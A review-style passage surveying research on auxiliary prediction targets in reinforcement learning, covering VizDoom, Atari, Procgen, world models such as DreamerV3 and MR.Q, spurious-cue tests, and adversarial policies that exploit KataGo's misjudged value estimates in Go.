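Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, expected predictions to help more as their horizon got closer to the agent's. An agent that gives weight to distant rewards needs features that predict distant events, so a target with a similar horizon should train similar features. They had agents in the first-person game VizDoom predict the discounted sum of each pixel's future values, with γ set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. With γ = 0, the target is the current image.

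The test showed no clear relationship between horizon and performance. Looking ahead worked better than reconstructing the image in two of three scenarios, but a longer horizon did not consistently help. The range of horizons was limited, since γ = 0.9 gives about 10 steps and the agent's own γ of 0.99 gives about 100.

The targets had a clearer effect on whether the agents learned at all. The base agent learned from sequences of 128 steps but failed when Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal shortened them to 8. At 8 steps with an auxiliary target, it matched or exceeded its original performance. Shorter sequences also meant fewer examples per update, but the agent without the target still failed when the researchers restored that number.

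Average scores don't show how much individual runs differed. At 32 steps without an auxiliary target, six of ten runs stopped improving early and the other four kept learning. A target could therefore raise the average just by reducing the number of stuck runs, without making the successful agents any better. Results also depended heavily on the weight given to the auxiliary loss, and the best weight differed between scenarios. The target helped even though some of the pixel predictions were poor and one stayed constant whatever happened.

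### Whose future to predict

In *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022) varied the policy that the predictions were about. They first trained a network only on auxiliary targets, then froze its features and trained a second network on them for the main task. The main tasks were two classic control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot, and two small grid worlds. The predictions were about one of four policies: acting at random, usually repeating the previous action, following the policy for the main task, or maximizing the predicted signal.

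When the signal was the observation itself, almost all the policies led to better results than training without auxiliary targets. The choice of policy made little difference in two tasks, and random actions worked best in another. When the signal was the change in the observation, the maximizing policy worked best in almost every task. The main-task policy was often among the least useful. It did well in the grid worlds, but in Acrobot it made learning slower than it was without auxiliary targets.

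This is surprising because predictions about the agent's own behaviour seem the most relevant to its value function. KataGo's ownership and score targets are of this kind, since they describe the outcomes of games between copies of the program. But each policy in the experiment also collected its own training data, so a maximizing policy may have helped by visiting more varied states. The result therefore doesn't show that KataGo's ownership predictions would work better under another policy.

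In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) found the opposite ranking with fixed data. They trained networks on stored Atari games to predict how often an agent acting at random would visit certain sets of states. Each set contained the screens for which a randomly initialized network output 1 rather than 0. Replacing the random policy with one that maximizes these visits lowered the median score considerably. They attribute the drop to instability, since a maximizing target tends to select overestimated actions, and stored data may not cover the states such a policy would reach.

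### Random targets

Features learned from random sets of screens were useful even though the sets had no designed meaning. Farebrother and colleagues froze these features and trained only a linear value function on top, using 3.75 million steps with rewards. In many games this matched DQN, an established agent that trains its whole network on 50 million steps. The comparison counts only steps with rewards, so it excludes the stored games used to train the features. Performance was much worse when the sets were more arbitrary, with a hash function assigning each screen so that a one-pixel difference could change its set.

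Zheng and colleagues divided the Atari screen into 16 patches, computed a random number from each, and trained the network to predict how these numbers would change after random sequences of up to eight actions. With 18 possible actions, this gives 2,320 predictions. On 49 Atari games and 12 DeepMind Lab tasks, these random targets matched or substantially outperformed hand-designed alternatives, including pixel control and predicting the value at several horizons.

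CURL, one of the hand-designed targets, trains the network to recognize when two altered copies come from the same frames. Its developers had shown gains after 100,000 steps, but it made the agent worse in the much longer runs of Zheng and colleagues. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the opposite pattern in simulated rats. Targets that required the network to choose between categories slowed early learning but improved the final policies. A short test can therefore be misleading about whether a target helps or hurts.

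A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues helps explain why the form of the auxiliary target matters. An agent wandered at random through a room of 7 by 7 cells, with a reward in one cell of the top row. The value loss could not change the trunk, so only the auxiliary target shaped the features. One target was the discounted number of future bumps into a wall. The room is symmetrical, so cells on opposite sides have the same expected number of bumps. The features did not distinguish these cells, so the learned value was symmetrical even though the reward was not.

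Another target was whether the agent would hit a wall after each possible sequence of moves. With sequences of three moves, the value error fell to zero. Three moves to the left and three to the right identify every column, because only the middle column has no wall within reach, and the same applies to the rows. Both targets used the same signal, but only the second required the network to represent the agent's position.

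Adding targets can make performance worse. Farebrother and colleagues varied the network's width and the number of targets, from 0 to 100. A network twice the standard width did best with 10 targets, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. They could not explain why more targets than this hurt performance, especially in smaller networks. Zheng and colleagues used far more predictions in a smaller network without such a loss, so the kind of target probably matters as well as the number.

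### Predicting observations and features

Dreamer uses prediction more extensively. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An encoder turns each observation into a compact code, and the model predicts the next code, the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the observation. The policy and value function learn from sequences of codes that the model generates, each about 15 steps long.

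The predictions of codes and rewards have a practical use, because they generate the imagined experience. The reconstructed image does not, since the policy never sees it. Reconstruction is therefore an auxiliary target in the strict sense, with the loss:

L_pred = −ln p(observation) − ln p(reward) − ln p(continue)

On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from training the features, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Results were more mixed for their earlier agent, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Stopping the reward loss from training that agent's features raised scores on 15 Atari games, lowered them on 22 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that features less tied to past rewards may generalize better, but the agent was scored on the same games it trained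 on, so the scores don't show whether this is true.

Reconstruction hurt the final scores of Jaderberg and colleagues' agent, while DreamerV3 depends on it. The agents differ in ways that could explain this. The older agent had two convolutional layers followed by 256 units, so details of the walls competed with useful features for capacity. DreamerV3 has up to 400 million parameters, and its policy learns inside its world model, so the model must represent much more than the next reward. Irrelevant detail can still be a problem. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that, with real-world scenes as backgrounds, a variant without reconstruction outperformed an earlier Dreamer more than fivefold.

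*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the predictions are useful without imagined experience. Its agent, MR.Q, trains its features to predict the next reward, the next state's features and whether the episode ends. The value function learns from those features, but its loss does not change them.

The reason this can work is that a value is a sum of future rewards. Suppose a weighted sum of the features z predicts the next reward, z·w, and a matrix W predicts the next features, zW. The reward one step later is then zW·w, the one after that zW²·w, and so on. Adding them up gives:

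value = z · (w + γWw + γ²W²w + …)

The same features can therefore express the value as a weighted sum. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the error in this value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the largest errors in the two predictions. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so small prediction errors can allow a large value error. In practice, MR.Q needs a nonlinear value function, and its scores fell sharply when the team replaced that function with a linear one.

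"Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" tested MR.Q on 118 environments with a single set of hyperparameters. MR.Q came first on both sets of DeepMind control tasks, while DreamerV3, which has about 40 times as many parameters, did better on Atari. The paper also measured what the predictive losses contributed by removing them and training the features through the value loss instead. A separate test kept all the predictions but changed the reward loss from cross-entropy over a range of possible rewards to squared error.

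| Tasks | A difference of 1 equals | Without predictive losses | With squared-error reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | The score of TD3, an older agent | −0.56 | +0.10 |
| DeepMind control, body readings | The maximum score | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| DeepMind control, images | The maximum score | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Atari, 1 million steps | The human score | −0.78 | −0.79 |

Predictive losses helped on all four benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Two of the benchmarks use the same 28 control tasks with different inputs. The losses helped less when the inputs were images, even though the network has more to work out from images. On Atari, a poorly chosen reward loss lowered performance as much as removing all the predictive losses, so a useful target can appear not to work when the wrong version of it is tested.

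### Robot models in 2026

Recent agents combine several of these ideas. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) adds three terms to the value loss, which train the agent to predict the next observation, its own future features and a short-term value. The short-term value serves the same purpose as in KataGo.

Other work adds targets to models that already predict their own future features. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), auxiliary heads raised planning success from 91.2% to 95.2% on one task, from 66.4% to 70.0% on another, and from 1.1% to 81.2% on a third task with three balls. The base model evidently lacked something essential for the third task but had most of what it needed for the other two. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) reports that a target about which states are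 reachable raised success on a set of robot manipulation tasks from 71.2% to 81.2%.

In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), the effect of auxiliary prediction depended on the target. Predicting optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image, lowered a robot model's success rate by 1.3 percentage points with few training examples and 0.7 with the full set. Predicting masks, which mark out regions of the image, raised it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. Removing video prediction had a much larger effect in *The Right Future for Action* (2026), reducing success on one benchmark by 22.7 points. These figures measure how often a robot or simulated agent completes its task, so they don't show whether a value function would become more accurate.

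### Why the gains are less even than in Go

Wu's rule of thumb about predicting the parts of an outcome is one possible explanation for these uneven results. Unlike ownership in Go, pixel changes, distances and images are not parts of the outcome, so predicting them helps only if it requires features that are also useful for the task. This is an interpretation that none of these studies tests.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that a prediction target helps more when it is part of the outcome. In the mazes of Mirowski and colleagues, predicting the next reward, which is part of the return, helped less than predicting depth from the same layers in four of five cases. MR.Q's targets are enough, at least in theory, to construct the value exactly, yet its gains varied widely. The maze comparison is uneven, though, because rewards there are rare and give little feedback, while depth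 gives 64 corrections per frame. Ownership gives dense feedback and is also part of the outcome. An experiment to separate these two advantages would have to keep the number of predictions fixed and vary only whether they add up to the reward.

The contrast with Go may also be smaller than it looks. Wu measured the ownership and score targets only in Go, with weights chosen for that game. Jaderberg and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Fujimoto and colleagues each used one method on dozens of tasks, which makes it possible to see differences between tasks.

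## Tests in which a misleading cue is planted or the setting changes

An agent that relies on an unreliable feature can still score well on its training tasks if the feature predicts the outcome there, so experimenters have to test the agent where that connection is broken. They can move it to new levels, where incidental details differ, or they can plant a cue such as a colour during training and reverse its meaning afterwards. Adding auxiliary targets helped in some of these tests and hurt in others, largely depending on whether the misleading cue also helped to predict the target.

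### A scoreboard that tracks progress

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a misleading cue in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarded them for moving right, and tested them on 11 other levels. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, showed that the agents depended heavily on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is deterministic, so in a familiar level the timer indicates how far the agent has come. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances.

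An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached 5,000 points in training, the score at which the ordinary agent's training ended. One fix, which works only if someone has already noticed the cue, is to cover the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. This raised the mean reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

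A linear version of the problem shows why training doesn't remove such a cue by itself. The agent sees two copies of the true state s. The copy W_c s has the same form in every level, while the form of W_θ s changes from level to level. Both copies are complete, and multiplying either one by the transpose of its matrix recovers s. If the best action is Ps, this policy is perfect within a single level for every value of α:

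action = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = P s

In a new level, W_θᵀ no longer recovers the state, so only α = 1 generalizes. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the second term. Starting from zero weights, it weights the two copies equally and ends at α = 1/2. With n training levels whose second copies have nothing in common, the same calculation gives the reliable copy a share of n/(n + 1), so adding levels reduces the reliance on level-specific details but does not eliminate it.

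Performance can drop sharply on new levels. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place. The networks scored 9 or 10 points out of 10 on those levels but 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones. Unfamiliar layouts may account for some of that drop, since CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

### How the value target brings in level-specific features

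Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning the value is itself a source of the problem. Their example comes from Ninja, a game in Procgen, which is a collection of 16 games with program-generated levels that vary in layout and background. Two Ninja levels open with equivalent scenes against different backgrounds. The best action is the same in both, but a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening scene has a value of about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. Because the scene doesn't show how long the level is, a network can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level, for instance by its black or blue background.

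Choosing an action doesn't require level-specific information. But if the policy and value heads share a trunk, the policy can come to rely on the level-specific features that value training produces.

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new levels, although their value predictions were less accurate at the end of training. In one Ninja level, the agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly at each step, which requires information about how many steps remained. The predictions of the agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared trunk, because a larger set of levels is harder to memorize and would improve generalization even if the trunk played no part.

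Their remedy uses two networks. One predicts the value and cannot change the policy's features. The other chooses actions and also predicts the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

Â_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) [ r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k) ]

Here V is the value network's output, and λ controls how far ahead the estimate looks. If the agent makes the progress that V predicted, every bracketed term is close to zero, whether the level is short or long. The background is therefore much less useful for predicting the advantage than for predicting the value. The policy network needs an extra target like this because earlier attempts to train it entirely separately from the value made little or no progress on many games.

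The fairest comparison is with PPG, an earlier method that also uses two networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict the value. With PPO's score set to 100, the method with the advantage target scored lower than PPG on the training levels (131.0 against 144.5) and higher on new ones (162.3 against 152.2). Raileanu and Fergus also tried adding a loss that trains the policy's features so that another network cannot predict which of two frames came first in an episode. This raised the score on new levels only to 163.7, a gain well within the variation between runs.

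Smaller experiments on four games tested the parts of the remedy separately. Performance on new levels fell when the policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage, and also when a single network predicted both. Adding a better target to a shared trunk did not undo the harm from the value target. Programs such as KataGo, which train all their heads on one trunk, may have the same problem.

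The remedy reduces only the policy's reliance on level-specific details. The values from the separate value network still rose steadily through the level, so that network probably relied on those details as before. Such details are less useful for predicting value in Go, because the whole board is visible and a win counts the same however many moves it takes.

### Extra targets on new levels

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested extra prediction targets on new Procgen levels. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches with it. The model already predicts future rewards, values and moves, and they added one of three targets: the future image, the network's own future features, or a contrastive target, which trains the network to pick out the frame that actually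 follows from the current one.

Each agent trained on 500 levels per game. The scores below are for new levels in all 16 games, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Each score is the median of three or five runs.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also predicting five steps ahead | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with future images | 0.57 |
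| MuZero with the contrastive target | 0.63 |
| MuZero with its own future features | 0.64 |

The second agent learned a model but did not use it to choose moves, so its gain of 0.09 over the first shows what the predictions contributed without search. MuZero also learned faster with the contrastive target, matching the standard version's final score on new levels after a third of the training.

Anand and colleagues compared agents that had reached the same score on the training levels. Those with extra prediction targets generally did better on new levels, so faster learning alone doesn't explain the gains. Wu's KataGo runs lack this kind of comparison at equal strength. It is the best evidence so far that prediction targets can improve robustness as well as learning speed, although it measures the whole agent's score rather than the accuracy of its value function.

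Part of the benefit seems to come from features that standard MuZero lacks. Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to redraw the screen from the network's features, without letting the decoder change them. In the game Chaser, standard MuZero's features for the current frame contained the character's precise position, but the features it predicted five steps ahead did not. With the image target, the features kept the position across those steps.

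The extra targets barely helped with only 10 training levels but helped substantially with 100 or more. One possible explanation is that a network trained on 10 levels can identify each one by its background and memorize what comes next, so it can predict the future without learning how the game works. With hundreds of levels, memorizing them all becomes harder than learning the general rules.

The benefit did not extend to tasks with new goals, where better features for describing a scene do not show which outcome is rewarded. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks and tested them on tasks with different rewards. Adding image prediction changed the success rate from 26.5% to 25.0% after training on 10 tasks and from 17.7% to 18.5% after training on 45.

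### A colour that changes meaning

New levels differ in many ways at once, so testing on them doesn't reveal which cue an agent relied on. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) planted a single cue in simulated control tasks. In each task, the agent controlled one of two bodies, A or B, which differed in details such as pole length and needed different policies. During training, body A was blue in 95% of episodes and body B was green in 95%. The test reversed these proportions.

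Their method, CMID, adds a loss that separates the features of a network from one another. It uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much X reveals about Y when Z is already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = E[ log ( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ) ]

The conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. In CMID, X is one feature, Y is all the others, and Z consists of the feature's value one step earlier and the last action. Conditioning on Z is necessary because colour and body are correlated in the training data, so features that are simply independent cannot represent both accurately. Both stay the same throughout an episode, so once the previous value of a pole-length feature is known, colour gives no further information about its current value. Separate features for length and colour are therefore independent given Z.

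Dunion and colleagues estimate this quantity by combining a feature's current value with the other features from a different moment that had a similar recent past. A second network learns to distinguish these mixtures from real examples, while the trunk learns features that make the two indistinguishable.

The table shows the average return over five runs, immediately after the reversal. It includes CURL, whose target is based on matching altered images, for comparison with an ordinary auxiliary target, though CURL uses a different base agent.

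| Task | Base agent | Base agent with CMID | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 233 | 746 | 262 |
| Walk | 461 | 794 | 286 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 940 | 386 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 826 | 306 |

CMID clearly helped in the first three tasks. In the fourth, the base agent's results varied so much that it is unclear whether CMID helped. On the pole task, Dunion and colleagues also tested 216 colours that had not appeared in training, and the average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it.

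These results show that changing what the trunk learns can make an agent much less dependent on a cue, but not that an auxiliary prediction target would have the same effect, since CMID constrains the features without giving them a quantity to predict. CURL sets a prediction problem, but colour helps solve it because two crops of one image usually have the same colours.

Dunion and colleagues also tried a version closer to KataGo's ownership target. It trained separate groups of features to predict the true properties of the state, such as positions, and then used those properties as the condition Z. This version did worse than CMID, which they attribute to the added complexity of training the classifiers. It combined prediction with the separation loss, so the effect of prediction alone is unknown.

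Even CMID needs some examples that contradict the cue. It kept working well as the correlation grew stronger, but its performance dropped when colour matched the body in 99% of episodes. It still did much better than the base agent in that case.

### Predicting a path without seeing it

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle in which extra targets are useless until the experimenter removes a shortcut. Several separate paths lead outward from a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the start, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because every node after the start has only one predecessor.

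Language models normally learn to predict each item in a sequence from the correct items before it. In this puzzle, a model that has already seen the second node on the path can find the third by looking up which connection leads away from the second. It can find every later node the same way, without knowing the goal. Only the first step away from the start requires planning, and once the model has learned this lookup, predicting the other nodes no longer trains it to plan.

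Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that their models used this shortcut. When they supplied a random first step, almost every model continued along that path to its end, even if the goal was elsewhere. They then replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with an uninformative symbol but kept the targets the same, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of connections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs for GPT-2 Large, an older language model, with paths of five nodes including the start.

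| Target | Earlier nodes shown in training | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | None to show | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Whole path | Yes | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Whole path | No | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

Learning to predict the rest of the path did not help the model choose the first step when the earlier nodes were visible, and its accuracy matched random guessing among the paths. When those nodes were hidden, training on the same targets led to almost perfect answers. The model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked back towards the start, using each later node as an intermediate step in finding the first one.

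Removing the shortcut can also make the targets too hard. GPT-2 Large failed completely when there were 20 paths, or when two paths had 20 nodes each. Among models trained from scratch, one small network solved the easiest version, and none of the others solved any version. The puzzle differs from a test with a changed cue, because the standard model already fails on new graphs of the kind it trained on.

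KataGo's target for the opponent's reply resembles the successful version, because KataGo also has to predict the reply without seeing the move before it. No one has tested whether this pushes KataGo towards planning in the same way.

### Distractions that follow a pattern

A target can also lead the network to use capacity on parts of the observation that are unrelated to the reward. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) studied two common targets under such distractions: reconstructing the next observation, and self-prediction, in which the network predicts its own next features. The distractions test whether a target helps the network find the features that matter for reward. They are not misleading cues, because they don't accompany reward even in training.

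The theory combines two independent processes, a game and a background. For some features of the game, the expected value at the next step is λ times the current value, where λ is an eigenvalue of the game's transition matrix. Features with large λ persist and are easy to predict. The background has its own eigenvalues μ, and the eigenvalues of the combined process are the products λμ. Because a constant feature has an eigenvalue of 1, the combined process includes features that describe only the game, with eigenvalue λ, and features that describe only the background, with eigenvalue μ.

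When a linear network learns by self-prediction alone, it tends to keep the features with the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the reward depends on a game feature with eigenvalue λ = 0.8, while a slow-moving background has features with eigenvalues μ = 0.95 and 0.9. A network with limited capacity will represent the background first. The most harmful distractions for this target are therefore those the network can predict well. Pure noise has no such effect, because it is unpredictable from one step to the next and so its μ is zero.

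The value loss can correct the problem better when the auxiliary target is self-prediction than when it is reconstruction. Voelcker and colleagues prove that self-prediction combined with value learning still permits a solution without value error, provided the reward depends on few enough features. Reconstruction can rule out every such solution, because it trains the trunk to represent whatever explains most of the observation.

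They tested the theory on five small games modelled on Atari, with 30 runs per condition. In the unmodified games, self-prediction was the better auxiliary target in three of the five. When they added random noise to the observations, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. When they instead added two copies of another game, *Freeway*, played with random actions, neither target showed a clear advantage over the other or over an agent with no auxiliary target, and in several cases the agents learned nothing. This agrees with the theory about which distractions are hardest, but not with the expectation that self-prediction would cope better with them.

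Voelcker and colleagues also scrambled the observations by multiplying them by a random matrix of zeros and ones. Every agent did much worse, but performance seemed to drop most for the one without an auxiliary target. In two games, self-prediction recovered more of the original performance than reconstruction did. An auxiliary target can therefore help with scrambled observations even if it doesn't help with a predictable distraction.

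### Features borrowed from another task

The opposite danger is that a target works as intended but makes the trunk learn features that another head wrongly relies on. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, studied this with images of two handwritten digits side by side. One head identifies the left digit and the other the right. The left digit does not affect the right digit, but their labels can be correlated in the training data.

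Suppose the right digit is either a 3 or an 8, and its blurred shape favours a 3 by odds of 3 to 2. In training, the two labels match 90% of the time, and the left digit is clearly an 8. The best estimate combines both pieces of evidence:

odds of a 3 = (3/2) × (1/9) = 1/6

The classifier correctly answers "8" under the training conditions. If the labels are unrelated in a new setting, that answer is wrong 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for two tasks with normally distributed features, the best classifier for one task gives some weight to the other task's features unless the two labels match exactly half the time. Even when they do, chance correlations in a limited dataset lead to the same mistake.

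The experiment compared a network for one digit with a network whose shared trunk served both heads, in training and after the relationship between the labels was changed. The shared network was slightly more accurate in training (98.7% compared with 98.1%) but less accurate after the change (84.6% compared with 87.4%). Irrelevant factors accounted for 32.8% of the outputs' response to all factors in the shared network, compared with 26.1% in the single-digit network. On a second artificial dataset, sharing raised this proportion from 12.8% to 24.6% and lowered accuracy after the change from 90.6% to 88.2%.

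Networks that shared a trunk across several tasks did better than separate networks on three scene-understanding datasets, by as much as 12% on one of them. On film ratings there was almost no difference, but one case shows how sharing can do harm in real data. Part of the network responded to words such as "strip" and "die" in film titles. The head for children's films used that part during training, which lowered its accuracy on later data.

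To correct this, Hu and colleagues split the trunk into modules, penalized correlations between them, and trained each head to use only the modules that were equally useful in two datasets with different conditions. This method raised average performance by 5.5% over ordinary shared training, but by only 3.0% without the comparison between datasets. Like retraining the last layer, it needs data where the misleading relationship is weaker or different.

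The same borrowing is less dangerous with ownership in Go, which is part of the result, than with the opponent's next move.

### Whether the cue also predicts the target

An extra target is most likely to improve robustness if predicting it requires the reliable feature and the misleading cue helps little. The path-finding puzzle comes closest to a controlled test, because Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the targets fixed and changed only whether the shortcut could predict them. Raileanu and Fergus instead changed the target from value to advantage, which made the background less informative, and performance on new levels improved. Predicting the ownership targets on the nine-region board also requires the reliable feature, and the misleading cue is of little help.

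This property doesn't guarantee success, as the harder path-finding puzzles show, and a target can help without it. For example, image prediction improved MuZero's scores on new levels even though backgrounds are useful for predicting images. It probably helped because it also added features MuZero had lacked, such as the character's future position. The value head may still use the cue as well, as on the nine-region board.

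CoinRun with a moved coin would be a good test of the rule, but no published experiment appears to vary the auxiliary targets there or in similar tests of goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the training method and the mix of levels instead. If the coin always lies beside the end wall in training, the rule predicts that even the coin's location, an apparently ideal target, would fail, because the network could predict it perfectly by finding the wall. If a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, the target would correct the network in every frame of those levels, while the reward would correct it only when the agent reached the coin.

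Such an experiment would also have to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is simply less capable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this by separately measuring how well agents achieve the goal they might have learned by mistake. This measurement is not used in training. In one game, agents need keys to open chests, and the test levels have at most three chests within reach. An agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

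## Attacks on trained Go programs and inspection of their networks

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo by adding stones to positions, which no opponent can do in a real game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beats KataGo with legal moves. Human amateurs easily beat this program, so it wins because KataGo misjudges positions rather than because it plays well. KataGo trains with ownership and score targets, but some other programs trained without them make the same errors. The attacks therefore give some evidence about whether those targets make a value function robust.

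The attacking program's network starts with random parameters. The program plays only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker must have a way to run that network but does not need to see its parameters. Wang and colleagues began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

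At first the attacker lost almost every game, so the result was nearly useless as a training label. The attacker also trained with KataGo's auxiliary losses, and Wang and colleagues credit these with letting it learn from games it lost. They did not train an attacker without the auxiliary losses for comparison.

### A predicted win by 134 points

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through the rest of the board. A human would call those stones dead, but under the rules in use they counted as alive until captured, so the area around them was not KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game, and the attacker won on points.

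The attack worked in 247 of 250 games against KataGo's network without search. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The mean squared error of the predicted score was 49,742, or a typical error of 223 points. For the attacker's network, evaluated at its second-to-last move, the mean squared error was 3.18, or a typical error of about 2 points.

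Training KataGo to predict the score had therefore not made its score predictions reliable in these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too different from those in its self-play games. The attacker's accuracy shows that a network can predict the score correctly if its training games include such positions.

Wang and colleagues stopped this attack by prohibiting KataGo from passing whenever it had a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new attacker against this protected version, the new attacker found a different weakness.

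### Capturing a ring of stones

The new attack is called the cyclic attack because it targets a group of stones that forms a closed ring. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually link up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until the whole ring can be captured, which usually decides the game.

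In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker placed the inner group around move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that the team's Go expert considered trivial for any human of comparable strength to find.

The attacker searched 600 positions per move. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

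| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games the estimate swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The attacker's own predictions changed more gradually and were less confident, although its network had about 1 million parameters and KataGo's had about 47 million.

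More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the attack but does not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten at the original 1,600 visits, but a correct one in eight at 500,000 visits. However, when an attacker was trained against deeper searches, the average number of moves between the last chance to save the ring and its capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits. A search corrects the value network's error only if it explores the right moves far enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

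### Programs without ownership or score targets

Leela Zero closely reproduces AlphaGo Zero, so its network has only policy and value heads. Wu entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reimplementation of AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged the positions, as KataGo had. A network can therefore make this error without being trained on ownership and score targets, and training on them did not prevent it in KataGo.

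The attacker trained on KataGo won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%), neither of which has these targets. These win rates may overstate how much safer the two programs are, because the attacker had learned to provoke KataGo's particular replies and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues did not retrain it for either program.

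In a later experiment, the attacker trained further against a newer KataGo network, and its win rate against the old network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. The old network had not changed, so the drop could not have come from an improvement in its judgement.

Even the few wins against Leela Zero and ELF are also significant. In the discussion where Wu reported his tests, the attack team noted that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the top 250. Their attacker, however, loses to weak amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a team member, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

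A program's style of play also affects how often the attack succeeds. As training progressed, the attacker began to lose more often to an early KataGo network. This network played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and these often happened to save the threatened group. Wang and colleagues examined the games and concluded that the network probably did not judge such groups any better.

Wu has suggested that a program which strongly maximizes its score may be easier to exploit, because it tends to ignore more of the opponent's moves to take points elsewhere, which gives an attacker several moves in a row to prepare a capture. KataGo's search rewards a larger predicted score as well as a win. The score target could therefore make KataGo easier to attack by changing which moves it chooses, even if the target improves the features in the trunk. None of the studies cited here tested this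 by switching off the reward for points.

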